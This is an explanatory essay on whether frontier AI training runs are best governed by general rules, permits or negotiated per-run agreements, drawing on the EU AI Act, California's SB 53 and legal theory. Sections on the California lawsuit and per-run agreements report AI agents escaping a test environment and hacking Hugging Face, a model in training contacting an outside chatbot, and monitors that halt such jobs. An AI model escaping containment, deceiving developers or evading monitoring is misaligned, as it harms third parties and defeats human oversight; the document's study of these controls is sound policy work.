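# General rules or individual agreements for governing frontier AI risks

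## Rules, individual decisions and agreements

Frontier AI means general-purpose AI systems at or near the highest capability any developer has reached. At a 2023 summit in the United Kingdom, more than 20 states, including the United States and China, acknowledged that people might deliberately misuse such systems and that the systems might act in ways nobody intended (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*). A government that wants to reduce these dangers can write a rule that binds every developer, or it can proceed case by case, ruling on a particular model or negotiating terms with a particular company. States negotiating with each other face the same choice, and they also have to decide how many of them should be party to an agreement.

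### Inside a training run

A training run is one planned computation that produces or substantially changes a model. The model is a network of adjustable numbers, called weights, and training means feeding it examples and correcting the weights when it gets something wrong. The usual measure of a run's size is FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform during training.

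According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review for policymakers, building a leading AI system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Developers first collect and clean data. They then begin pre-training, in which the model processes billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model with broad knowledge. Post-training refines it, partly through further training on selected material and partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. Post-training needs less computing power and more human labour than pre-training, and developers usually alternate between training and testing. They also save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, which they can test, return to after a fault, or train further. Finally,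 they combine the model with filters, a chat window and other software, and release it either as a service or as weights that anyone can download.

The stages overlap in practice, and different firms sometimes carry out different ones. Since early 2025, capability gains have also come increasingly from post-training and from using more computing power when a model runs. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) therefore warns that rules based on the scale of pre-training may no longer identify the most capable models.

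A government could step in at almost any of these points, the earliest being before the run starts. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a gradual approach in which companies first notify the government of planned frontier runs, later submit a risk assessment, and in time may need approval for each run, much as regulators already approve rocket launches. Frontier runs are expensive and take a lot of planning, so companies should have time to prepare an application.

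Once the training run is under way, a regulator can examine its checkpoints. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) proposes that developers monitor risk indicators throughout training and apply matching safeguards whenever an indicator crosses its threshold. A regulator could ask developers for the same readings.

A run can also stop between stages. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that in August 2026 OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. The company also kept many other workloads paused until it could move them to more secure environments. These pauses show that stopping partway is technically feasible, but OpenAI chose them itself, so they are not evidence that a government could have forced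 them.

Governments so far have the most practice overseeing AI models at release. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), examines models before the public gets them. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on still unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

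Oversight can also continue after a model is released. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that the firms that rent out computing power for training also run finished models for users, so their duties to know their customers and keep records could in principle extend to use. But the paper notes that monitoring individual queries intrudes on users' privacy in a way that monitoring a training run does not, and that oversight through the large cloud companies alone would miss models whose weights anyone can download.

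Anyone drafting a duty has to be careful with the word "deployment". *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines it as releasing a system to certain users or applying it to certain real-world tasks, and counts designing, training, fine-tuning and adding safeguards as "development". A company can use a model on its own code long before any customer has access to it, and a duty that begins only at public release would not cover that period.

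### Who has to agree

A general rule is a norm that a lawmaker sets in advance for everyone who meets a stated description. For example, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the models that California's frontier AI act defines as frontier models and those that the EU's AI Act classifies as general-purpose models with systemic risk. Both laws apply to OpenAI without its agreement because its models fit the descriptions, and any other developer whose models fit them has the same duties.

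A standard is a general norm in open terms, such as "adequate safeguards", and someone has to decide what it requires when applying it. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) uses the word "principles" for what lawyers often call standards. Its sample wordings range from "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure" to a rule that developers must test for dangerous capabilities by following a named protocol. Most real requirements fall somewhere between these, and the right level of detail may differ from one requirement to the next.

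*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992), an economic comparison of the two forms, distinguishes them by when their content is set rather than by how detailed they are. A rule's content is set before people act, and a standard's afterwards. On this view, a rule can be very crude, such as a ban on training runs above a certain size, and applying a standard can be very elaborate, such as when a court weighs forty pages of expert evidence on what precautions were adequate.

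An individual decision is a permission, refusal or order that an authority issues for one developer, model or run. German law calls this an administrative act. A German report for ACA-Europe, an association of Europe's supreme administrative courts, gives the legal definition as any order, decision or other sovereign measure that an authority takes to regulate an individual case. Because the measure is sovereign, the authority does not need the agreement of the person affected, although it normally has to hear them first and give reasons.

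An individual agreement is negotiated over one developer, model or run, and it binds only those who accept it. One that covers a single training run is a per-training-run agreement. CAISI's individual agreements are broader, since each covers one developer's models over time. Anthropic and OpenAI made theirs in August 2024 and have since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, as MeriTalk reported. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed theirs in May 2026. Participation is voluntary, according to Tom's Hardware. NIST said that the agreements support information-sharing and "voluntary product improvements", and it did not mention any power to block a release when it announced them.

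Individual decisions and agreements can look alike. A company that applies for a permit has chosen to apply, which resembles consent, but the authority still sets the terms. A company may also sign an agreement mainly because it expects an order if it refuses. German law explicitly allows an authority to conclude an agreement with the person to whom it would otherwise have addressed its decision. A company under such pressure consents less freely than an equal party would, but it still has some bargaining power because the authority cannot conclude the agreement without its consent.

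### What it means to typify a risk

To typify a risk is to describe it as a type, with a common cause, a common measure and a common remedy, so that a general rule can cover it. Speeding, for example, hurts people in much the same way whatever the driver or car, because stopping distances lengthen and impacts get harder. Police can measure it with a radar gun, and the remedy is to slow down. A lawmaker can therefore set a limit of 50 without knowing anything about individual drivers. Police enforcing the limit will sometimes stop a careful driver on an empty road and miss a reckless one doing 45, but most people accept those errors in return for a limit that everyone can understand.

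Road authorities tend to use individual permits for loads such as an 80-metre wind-turbine blade. The danger of taking one through a town depends on the particular bends and bridges and the time of day, so a speed limit would be of little help. Much of the disagreement over frontier AI is about whether dangerous models are more like speeding cars, which a general rule can govern, or more like the blade, which needs an individual decision.

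### How general, and how many parties

Discussions of international AI agreements often confuse how general a norm is with how many parties make it. A general norm covers everything that fits a description, while an individual one covers a single case. The arrangements that Wasil and colleagues studied, together with one of CAISI's, include both kinds of norm made by two parties and both kinds made by many. People easily assume, however, that an agreement among many states will be general and that a deal between two parties will cover a single case.

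| | Two parties | Three or more parties |
|---|---|---|
| **General norm** | START treaties: limits on the strategic nuclear weapons of the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia | Chemical Weapons Convention: one ban for 193 member states |
| **Terms for one case** | CAISI's agreement with xAI: testing of one company's models | 2015 Iran nuclear deal: limits on one country's nuclear programme, agreed between Iran and six powers |

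START counts as general even though it bound only two states, because its limits applied to whole classes of weapons on both sides. The Iran deal involved seven states but counts as individual because it dealt with a single nuclear programme, trading limits and inspections for the lifting of sanctions. Statutes and permits are not in the table because one state makes them alone.

CAISI's agreement with xAI is also the only entry with a company as a party. This matters because a company is subject to the law of the state it negotiates with. If the talks fail, the state may be able to legislate, and if the agreement is a binding contract, a court can enforce it. When two states negotiate, there is no legislature above them. Even the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, can only report a breach and leave the response to the UN Security Council and its member states.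 States can also withdraw, as the United States did from the Iran deal in 2018, two years after it took effect.

Private companies do much of the AI training, but they would not be parties to an agreement between states. To bind them, each government would have to put its commitments into a domestic statute, permit condition or contract.

### One run under four treatments

Suppose that a developer plans a run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations (FLOP). On 100,000 chips that each perform 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the run takes 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days. The developer and all the legal provisions that follow are invented.

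Under a general rule, the legislature has made most of the decisions before anyone plans this run. Suppose its statute sets a compute threshold of 1e26 FLOP, the amount of training computation above which legal duties apply. A developer above the threshold must notify the regulator a month ahead, protect the weights with a listed set of security measures, and test for listed dangerous capabilities before release. The engineers can see that their planned run is five times the threshold, so they know their duties before it starts. A rival with a run of 2e26 FLOP has the same duties, while one with a run of 9e25 has none. The regulator only checks compliance, and no official considers whether this particular model is dangerous. The statute uses computation because developers have to know whether a duty covers them before they must comply with it, and Schuett and colleagues note that capabilities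 can emerge unpredictably during training.

If the list were replaced with a single standard, that anyone who trains a frontier model must have adequate safeguards, the developer would first decide what is adequate and start the run in March. The regulator or a court would make the binding decision later, perhaps in November, perhaps after a thief has copied a checkpoint. If the regulator published guidance in the meantime, it would define part of what "adequate" means before that decision, and the standard would become more like a rule.

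Under a permit system, the regulator judges this particular run before it starts. It reads the developer's file and can refuse, approve, or approve with conditions. For example, it might allow pre-training up to 2e26 FLOP, which the cluster would reach after about 46 days, and then require a halt while testers examine the checkpoint. The developer can argue, appeal or drop the project, but it cannot lawfully begin without the permit. This system still depends on a general rule, because a lawmaker must first have specified which runs need a permit.

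In a negotiated agreement, the two sides decide the terms together, at whatever point they agree. The agency might want the same halt at 2e26 FLOP and a copy of the model with its safeguards removed, which developers already often supply to CAISI. The developer might want the tests finished in ten days and its methods kept secret. They sign an agreement that allows fifteen days. Even if its conditions matched the permit's word for word, the legal position would differ, because the developer could have refused and, in a country with no other law on the subject, started the run anyway. The agreement also doesn't bind the developer's rival, which hasn't signed one.

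If two states negotiated over the run instead, they might agree to allow it only with foreign inspectors in the data centre. The developer would learn of the terms from its own government, which would need one of the other three treatments, or a separate agreement with the developer, to make them binding.

### Where the debate takes place

Very little of the literature compares these options directly. Legal scholars such as Kaplow discuss rules and standards. Writers on regulation discuss approval, licensing and safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a stated use or stage. In work on treaty design, Wasil and colleagues compare five security arrangements by their purposes, powers, governance and known breaches. Few works draw on all three fields. Schuett and colleagues come close to combining two of them, drawing on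 recent scholarship about frontier AI regulation and decades of academic work on regulatory approaches, but they do not name treaty design among their literatures. Inconsistent vocabulary also makes comparison harder. Lawyers use "standard" to mean an open-ended norm, while engineers usually mean a precise technical specification.

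## The case for general rules

Supporters of general rules usually argue first that an agency dealing with each developer separately has to work out what safety requires every time. It may ask more of a company its officials dislike than of one with political connections, and neither company can know beforehand what the agency will require. A general rule sets the requirements once, so developers in the same position get the same treatment and know their duties before they commit hundreds of millions of dollars to a training run. Officials can check compliance without judging each model from scratch, and nobody gains much by flattering or threatening an individual regulator.

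OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also once compared building AI safeguards to making driving safer through better roads, seat belts and traffic laws, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). They were arguing for wide access to AI rather than for any particular statute, but seat belt and traffic laws apply equally to every driver.

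### Fuller on law without rules

The legal philosopher Lon Fuller made a classic version of this argument in *The Morality of Law* (1964), through a story about an inept king called Rex who fails to make law in eight ways. *Fuller's Ways to Fail to Make Law* (2008) lists the first as never arriving at rules at all, so that Rex must decide every issue ad hoc. He gives up on drafting a code and judges disputes one at a time, hoping that principles will emerge. None do, and his subjects can learn nothing from one case about the next. Later he writes rules but keeps them secret, and then makes rules for things people have already done.

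Fuller thought that each failure pointed to a feature that law must have. Pomona College's *Fuller on Law and Morality* (2024) contrasts this with the view of H. L. A. Hart, another legal philosopher. For Hart, a norm counts as law, whatever its content, if it passes the test that its legal system recognises, such as a vote in Congress and the president's signature. A statute that let an agency treat each AI developer as it liked could pass Hart's test, but Fuller would have doubted that it gave developers any law to follow.

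But Fuller's argument doesn't go as far as supporters of general rules might like. He required that there be rules, but he treated the further demand that laws name nobody and apply to whole classes of people as a matter of fairness, outside what he called the inner morality of law. So he objects to a government that makes only individual decisions, but gives no reason to object to a permit that an agency grants under published criteria.

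Fuller's seventh failure of lawmaking is changing rules so often that people cannot guide their actions by them. This counts even against some general rules, since a legislature that amended its thresholds every few months to keep up with frontier AI would be doing much the same.

### What rules do well and badly

*Problems with Rules* (Sunstein, 1995) is more even-handed. Rules allow officials to settle cases "without closely inspecting the details of disputes", and most of their advantages and disadvantages follow from that. An official who cannot consider who is asking has fewer chances to be biased and some protection against pressure. Suppose a national champion wants to start training before it has secured its weights. An official with a rule can refuse by citing the statute, while one who is negotiating has to explain why this company, with these investors and this many jobs, does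 not deserve an exception.

Because general rules don't account for the details of each case, they cover some cases they shouldn't and miss some they should. They also become outdated as circumstances change. Developers who know the exact threshold can stay just below it, for instance by planning a training run of 9.9e25 FLOP when the threshold is 1e26. Strict rules can also make discretion less visible, because someone still chooses which violations to pursue.

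Sunstein suggests several ways to reduce these problems. Legislators can prefer rules that allocate entitlements and leave the outcomes to private choice. A cap on total training computation, with shares that developers can trade, would be a rule of this kind, although it would do little about a single dangerous run within the cap. Officials and citizens can also have a legitimate way to revise a rule where it is too rigid. Sometimes lawmakers have to compare a rule with case-by-case judgment in the particular setting.

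### Kaplow's arithmetic

Kaplow offers a way to make part of that comparison, by looking at how much work rules and standards require. A rule takes a lot of work to write, because the lawmaker has to find out in advance what conduct is safe enough. A standard takes little work to write but a lot to follow and enforce, because everyone who wants to obey it has to predict what it requires, and a court or regulator has to work that out again afterwards.

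His argument reduces to a simple inequality. Let R and S be the costs of writing the rule and the standard, and let r and s be the costs of applying each to one case. After n cases the rule has cost R + rn and the standard S + sn. If the rule costs more to write and less to apply, it is cheaper overall once

n > (R − S) / (s − r).

With invented figures of R = 20, S = 2, s = 3 and r = 0.2, all in millions of dollars, the break-even point is 18 / 2.8, or about 6.4 cases.

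| Number of cases | Total cost of the rule | Total cost of the standard |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 21.0 | 17 |
| 7 | 21.4 | 23 |
| 30 | 26.0 | 92 |

The result depends heavily on what counts as a case. For Kaplow, the cost of applying a law includes what people spend on interpreting it before they act, so each decision that requires interpretation counts. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, which seems to favour the standard, but one developer may ask the same question about weight security at every new data centre and checkpoint, and a rule answers it at little cost each time. Kaplow adds that people who can find out cheaply what the law requires are more likely to comply, so a rule may also change behaviour more than a standard with the same eventual content.

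The comparison changes if the rule goes out of date. With three cases a year, a rule that lasts becomes less costly than the standard in the third year, when the totals are 21.8 and 29. If the legislature has to rewrite the rule every year at full cost, the three-year total rises to 61.8, and the gap widens every year after that. Over the long run, an annual rewrite is worth its cost only if there are more than 20 / 2.8, or about 7.1, cases every year. A rule for frontier AI could well be worth its cost, but only if its drafters can rewrite it fairly cheaply or if it covers many similar decisions.

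These sums leave out the harm from mistakes. One catastrophic run would outweigh any saving in the table, whether a crude rule permitted it or a developer started it after misjudging a vague standard. A more detailed rule might prevent some of these mistakes, but it would cost more to write, and drafters can only include the distinctions they know about.

A permit for a single run resembles a standard in Kaplow's model because an official examines each case, but a permit gets its content before the developer acts rather than after. The developer has to wait for the decision, but then knows exactly what it may do, as it would under a rule. Permits also change the authority's costs, because officials must examine every run before there is a finished model, whereas under a standard they might investigate only one in ten. Evidence that rules are cheaper than standards therefore does not yet show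 that they are cheaper than permits.

### How the EU turned a danger into a type

The EU's AI Act defines a loosely understood danger so that a general rule can cover it. It defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models that has a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society that could spread at scale. Engineers could not tell from this definition alone whether a planned training run is covered, so Article 51 presumes that a model has the relevant "high-impact capabilities" if its training used more than 1e25 FLOP in total. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. In the invented example of one run under four treatments, a rival's run escaped the duties altogether,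 but at 9e25 FLOP it would be nine times the EU's threshold.

When a provider notifies the Commission, it can argue that its model, exceptionally and because of its specific characteristics, presents no systemic risk. The Commission then accepts or rejects the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold as presenting systemic risk, based on criteria such as its benchmark performance and number of users. This is close to the kind of legitimate revision Sunstein had in mind. It only partly answers the complaint that compute thresholds capture the wrong models as training methods improve, because each correction requires an individual decision.

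Article 55 sets out what providers of these models have to do:

- evaluate the model with standardised, up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level
- record serious incidents and report them to the authorities without undue delay
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity

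Much of this is open-ended. "Adequate" cybersecurity is a standard in Kaplow's sense, and so, mostly, is the duty to mitigate. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, supplies more of the content in advance. Its safety chapter requires every signatory to examine four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation of people. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks their own model might pose. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign must show the Commission that it complies with the Act by other adequate means.

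These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. It can request documents and information, evaluate a model itself, and require a provider to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine providers, including for failing to answer a request or giving misleading answers. The maximum fine is 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that would be €600 million.

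### California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 1e26 operations, counting later fine-tuning, and places its main duties on "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

SB 53 describes the danger more concretely than the EU's Act does. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things. It might give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It might, without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or do something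 that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a human did it. Or it might evade the control of its developer or user.

Large developers must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how they handle these risks. Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025) lists the required topics, including the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights and the response to critical safety incidents. The framework must also cover how the developer reviews its risk assessments before it releases a model or uses one extensively inside the company. This partly covers the period before public release, which a duty starting only at release would miss. Developers must publish a transparency report before releasing a new frontier model, and they may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

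Governor Gavin Newsom described the law as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Supporters welcomed it as a first step towards transparency, while critics thought its requirements could burden developers and slow innovation. New York followed with the RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027 and, after amendments, uses largely the same definitions and thresholds. It gives developers less time to report incidents and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Illinois has a related measure, SB 315. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, traces the frameworks in both states to California's law.

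| | EU AI Act | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Training computation** | Above 1e25 FLOP, open to rebuttal | Above 1e26 | Above 1e26 |
| **Revenue needed for the main duties** | None | Over $500 million | Over $500 million |
| **Deadline for incident reports** | "Without undue delay" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours |
| **Highest penalty** | 3% of turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat |

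The copying is some evidence for the general approach. Three legislatures, all with Democratic majorities, thought they could describe who should be covered and what risks they feared. Two of them reused much of California's work, which in Kaplow's terms lowers the cost of writing the rule. But the copying doesn't show that California's definitions are right, since the other two states would have copied any mistake in them.

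### What has happened under these laws

SB 53 has only a limited record so far. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, presented it as a blueprint for transparency measures that generate evidence. A year later, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues explained at length that policymakers who act early may entrench measures that don't work, while those who wait may leave the public exposed. SB 53 is meant to ease that dilemma by having companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while public bodies check the companies' claims. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) had outlined this "trust but verify" approach before the law passed.

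Their report is mainly a guide to implementing SB 53, and it does not claim that the law has already made models safer. It leaves several basic questions open, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. It also concludes that California needs stronger capacity to evaluate models and must ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Since finishing their work on the report, one contributor has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, and another has joined Anthropic. Some contributors' closeness to the subject probably makes the report well informed about the practical difficulties, but it is not an outside audit.

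The state's most prominent legal action followed an attack in July 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 16 November the attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging it had knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), his office counts the attack as one of at least 80 cyber incidents and accuses the company of obstructing its inquiries. No court has tested the allegations.

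The suit rests on public nuisance and on California's Unfair Competition Law, a general statute on business conduct named in Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). None of the press reports mentions a claim under SB 53. But the Unfair Competition Law covers business practices that other statutes make unlawful, so a breach of SB 53 could in principle support a claim under it.

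Nobody has reported why Bonta chose these grounds, but the wording of SB 53 suggests one possible reason. Under that law, a loss of control counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury. A separate category covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but the deception must show a materially increased catastrophic risk. California's legislature wrote these categories for catastrophes, so they may not cover an early warning like a break-in that used stolen credentials and hurt nobody, even though few people would call it harmless.

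Bonta is therefore relying on standards. If the case goes to judgment, a court will decide, well after the event, what safeguards OpenAI should have had. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he wants a court order changing the company's practices and the surrender of any profits from those he considers risky. He also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of the 80 alleged incidents as one violation, the penalties would total $200,000, so the order matters far more.

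OpenAI's reply to the suit supports the case for general rules. Its spokesperson said that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. If he is right about the other labs, an order that makes only OpenAI build safer test environments would leave the same danger at those labs and put OpenAI at a competitive disadvantage. A rule on containing agents during tests would have covered all of them, and OpenAI would have known before July what it had to do. But someone would have had to foresee the need for such a rule by then, and neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act contains one.

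Speed is another weakness, as four months passed between the attack and the complaint. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) had already objected that SB 53 contains no emergency response. The group argued that if officials learned from a company's disclosures that a catastrophe was imminent, they would need legal authority to act quickly, and that any federal law should provide it. In the EU, the Commission's power to have a model restricted or withdrawn partly provides this authority. The objection is therefore specific to SB 53, because a general statute can create emergency powers, though using them would still require a decision about a particular model.

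### If developers write their own plans

All these laws are more specific about who must act than about what they must do. SB 53 requires developers to have a framework but lets them choose the danger levels in it and the response to each. Signatories to the EU's Code likewise define their own risk tiers and criteria for acceptable risk. A critic of general rules can fairly say that, although the statute is the same for everyone, the duties that matter differ from company to company, much as if each had negotiated its own agreement.

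The legislative history gives the critic some support. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to take reasonable care against unreasonable risks of critical harm, but Newsom vetoed it in 2024. New York's legislature first passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have forbidden the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of such harm, but later amendments removed that ban. Both provisions were general, and the duties that survived were mostly to plan and disclose.

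Letting developers write their own plans also makes it harder to treat them equally. Suppose one developer's framework says it will not release a model that helps novices with a dangerous step in growing a pathogen in more than 5% of trials, while another's says it will take "appropriate measures". If both release models that score 7%, the first has broken its framework and may owe a penalty, while the second can probably defend itself. The developer that made the more specific commitment has taken on more legal risk, which gives it a reason to make its commitments vaguer.

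Supporters can reasonably reply that California's law differs from negotiated agreements because it imposes a general duty to plan, publish and comply, even though it leaves much of the plan's content open. A large developer in California must have a framework, and the state gives nothing in exchange. The framework is public, so rivals, journalists and legislators can compare it with others. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the change and a justification within 30 days. An agreement between an agency and one company need not have any of these features.

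Laws that require companies to write a safety plan and follow it are also common outside AI. American meat plants have had to write their own hazard-control plans since the late 1990s, because meat can become contaminated at different points in different plants. But those plants also have government inspectors on site and face common tests for contamination, so a plant with a weak plan has a good chance of being caught. Frontier AI has far less inspection and common testing. The answer to the critic therefore depends on whether lawmakers add common minimum requirements, such as a list of tests that every framework must include, as they learn which ones work. Without such requirements, the public can learn what each company intends to do but has little assurance that it is good enough.

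Checking the plans also involves individual terms. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes agreements with outside evaluators that OpenAI announced in November 2026. Apollo Research will examine whether selected models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. Goodfire will analyse models during training. METR will carry out two assessments focused on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own alignment tests. OpenAI said the evaluators would get different access, including checkpoints, source code and conversations with engineers, depending on what each evaluation needs.

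OpenAI linked these agreements to its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary accord that six technology companies signed in September. A statute could turn these commitments into a duty for every large developer, with minimum rights of access and protection for evaluators who publish unwelcome findings. Developers would lose much of their freedom to choose a lenient evaluator, but separate terms would still be needed because no legislature could specify in advance what METR should look for in a particular training run.

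## The case for agreements on each training run

OpenAI and METR agreed on what METR should look for in one training run. An agency could extend this approach to the whole run by negotiating with the developer over how large the run may get, who may inspect it and when it must stop.

Frontier training runs are rare enough that negotiating an agreement for each one is practical. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, points out that only a few firms build frontier systems, so the law can follow what they do without a huge increase in state capacity. An agency could probably manage negotiations with a dozen developers. The runs are also expensive, so negotiation would add relatively little to their cost. If a run costs $300 million and the two sides spend $3 million negotiating its terms, the cost rises by 1%.

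The developer also knows things that a legislature doesn't, and it often learns them late. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long-running tasks that failed during limited internal use in ways the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and then restored limited access. In September another model, still in training, exploited a configuration error and contacted an outside chatbot. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that a monitor, a second model that watches the first, detected this. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI then halted training of its most capable models for 11 days. A lawmaker drafting a statute that spring could not have known about either failure, but an official with access to the run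 could have sought new terms within days.

General duties are also hard to write while experts disagree about what works. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) found no stable scientific consensus on the subject, and noted that most risk management standards for AI were meant for narrower systems. Detailed statutory duties could therefore entrench a mistake. Negotiators don't know the right terms either, but each agreement covers only one training run, and they can try again with the next model, which may need different terms anyway.

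An agency that negotiates can also offer something in return for access. Ball suggests a trade of this kind, though not for single runs. Developers would opt in to oversight by private bodies that the government authorises, and in return the law would protect them from tort claims (lawsuits for compensation) over their customers' misuse of models. An agency could instead offer confidentiality, a guaranteed decision date or help from its own experts, who may find flaws before criminals do. When CAISI tested OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent in 2025, it found two new vulnerabilities and built an attack that succeeded about half the time, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025).

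### What an agreement would contain

In the earlier hypothetical run of 5e26 FLOP, 100,000 chips work for about 116 days, and the developer has agreed to halt at 2e26 FLOP. The full agreement would need at least nine clauses.

The first part of the agreement names the parties. The developer signs for itself and its subsidiaries, since it could otherwise move the training run to a subsidiary to avoid the agreement. If the developer rents chips from a data centre, the data centre's owner should sign too, because the owner can measure the computation and switch off the machines.

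Then the parties define the run by naming the weights it starts from, the cluster it uses and the stages of training. OpenAI already has a system that would make this fairly precise. According to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026), its Control Room gives every research job its own ID, whether the job is a reinforcement learning experiment, an evaluation or a data-processing task. The agreement could list the IDs of the jobs in the run and include any later job that starts from one of the run's checkpoints.

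The agreement might cap planned computation at 5e26 FLOP, with a 10% allowance. The parties also have to agree on what counts towards the cap. In reinforcement learning, a model uses a lot of computation to produce attempts at a task before its weights are updated, and a developer could report a much smaller total by leaving those attempts out. The parties can check the reported total against chip-hours, since this run should take about 278 million of them and the data centre's owner will have its own records.

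The access clause covers code, training data, checkpoints and records of what the model did during training. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that METR said in October 2026 that evaluators should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to an employee's. Developers worry that evaluators will carry secrets to rivals, so the clause should also set the conditions evaluators work under. In a pilot that summer, METR and another safety nonprofit, Redwood Research, each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's monitoring system. Both worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises, and had an escort on site, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

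Engineers adjust a training run constantly, so the agreement has to list the changes they can make without asking the agency for consent again. They could restart after a hardware fault, fix bugs or change how fast the model learns. They would need consent to connect the model to the internet, give it a new tool, or start rewarding it for a new kind of task, such as finding software vulnerabilities. The agency might have two working days to answer. If its silence counts as consent, an understaffed agency will approve nearly everything by default.

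Some stopping conditions are scheduled, like the halt at 2e26 FLOP, and others depend on events. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes an internal rule that the parties could copy into an agreement. When monitoring identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. Unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Control Room can then cut off the job's model output within 35 seconds. This would stop reinforcement learning, which needs a steady supply of new output, but pre-training doesn't, so the parties would need another way to stop it. The agency would also want the power to order a halt itself, and the developer would want to know what evidence would end the halt.

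Disclosure was one of the weaker parts of the METR and Redwood pilot. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. The evaluators could not independently disclose those redactions. In an agreement with a government, the government's agency should see everything. The developer could reasonably keep methods out of the public version, but not findings about danger, and that version could show where material is missing.

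Remedies need more thought than in an ordinary contract, because a court normally compensates the injured party for its loss, and an agency loses no money when a developer trains past the ceiling. The developer could instead pay a deposit of $50 million, to be forfeited for a serious breach, and agree to lock the resulting checkpoints until testers have examined them. While the run is still going, a quick court order to stop it would be more useful than either remedy.

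The last clause sets the expiry date. The agreement should continue after training ends, because OpenAI discovered the new failures in its long-task model only when people inside the company used it. The agreement might run until six months after internal use begins, but the duty to protect the weights should last as long as the developer keeps them.

### How a safety case works

Before signing, the agency has to decide whether the run is safe enough on these terms. In a safety case, the developer sets out its reasons for believing that it is, in a form that others can check. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) treats safety cases as arguments about deployment and notes their long use in safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* extends them to development, so a developer could also write one for a training run.

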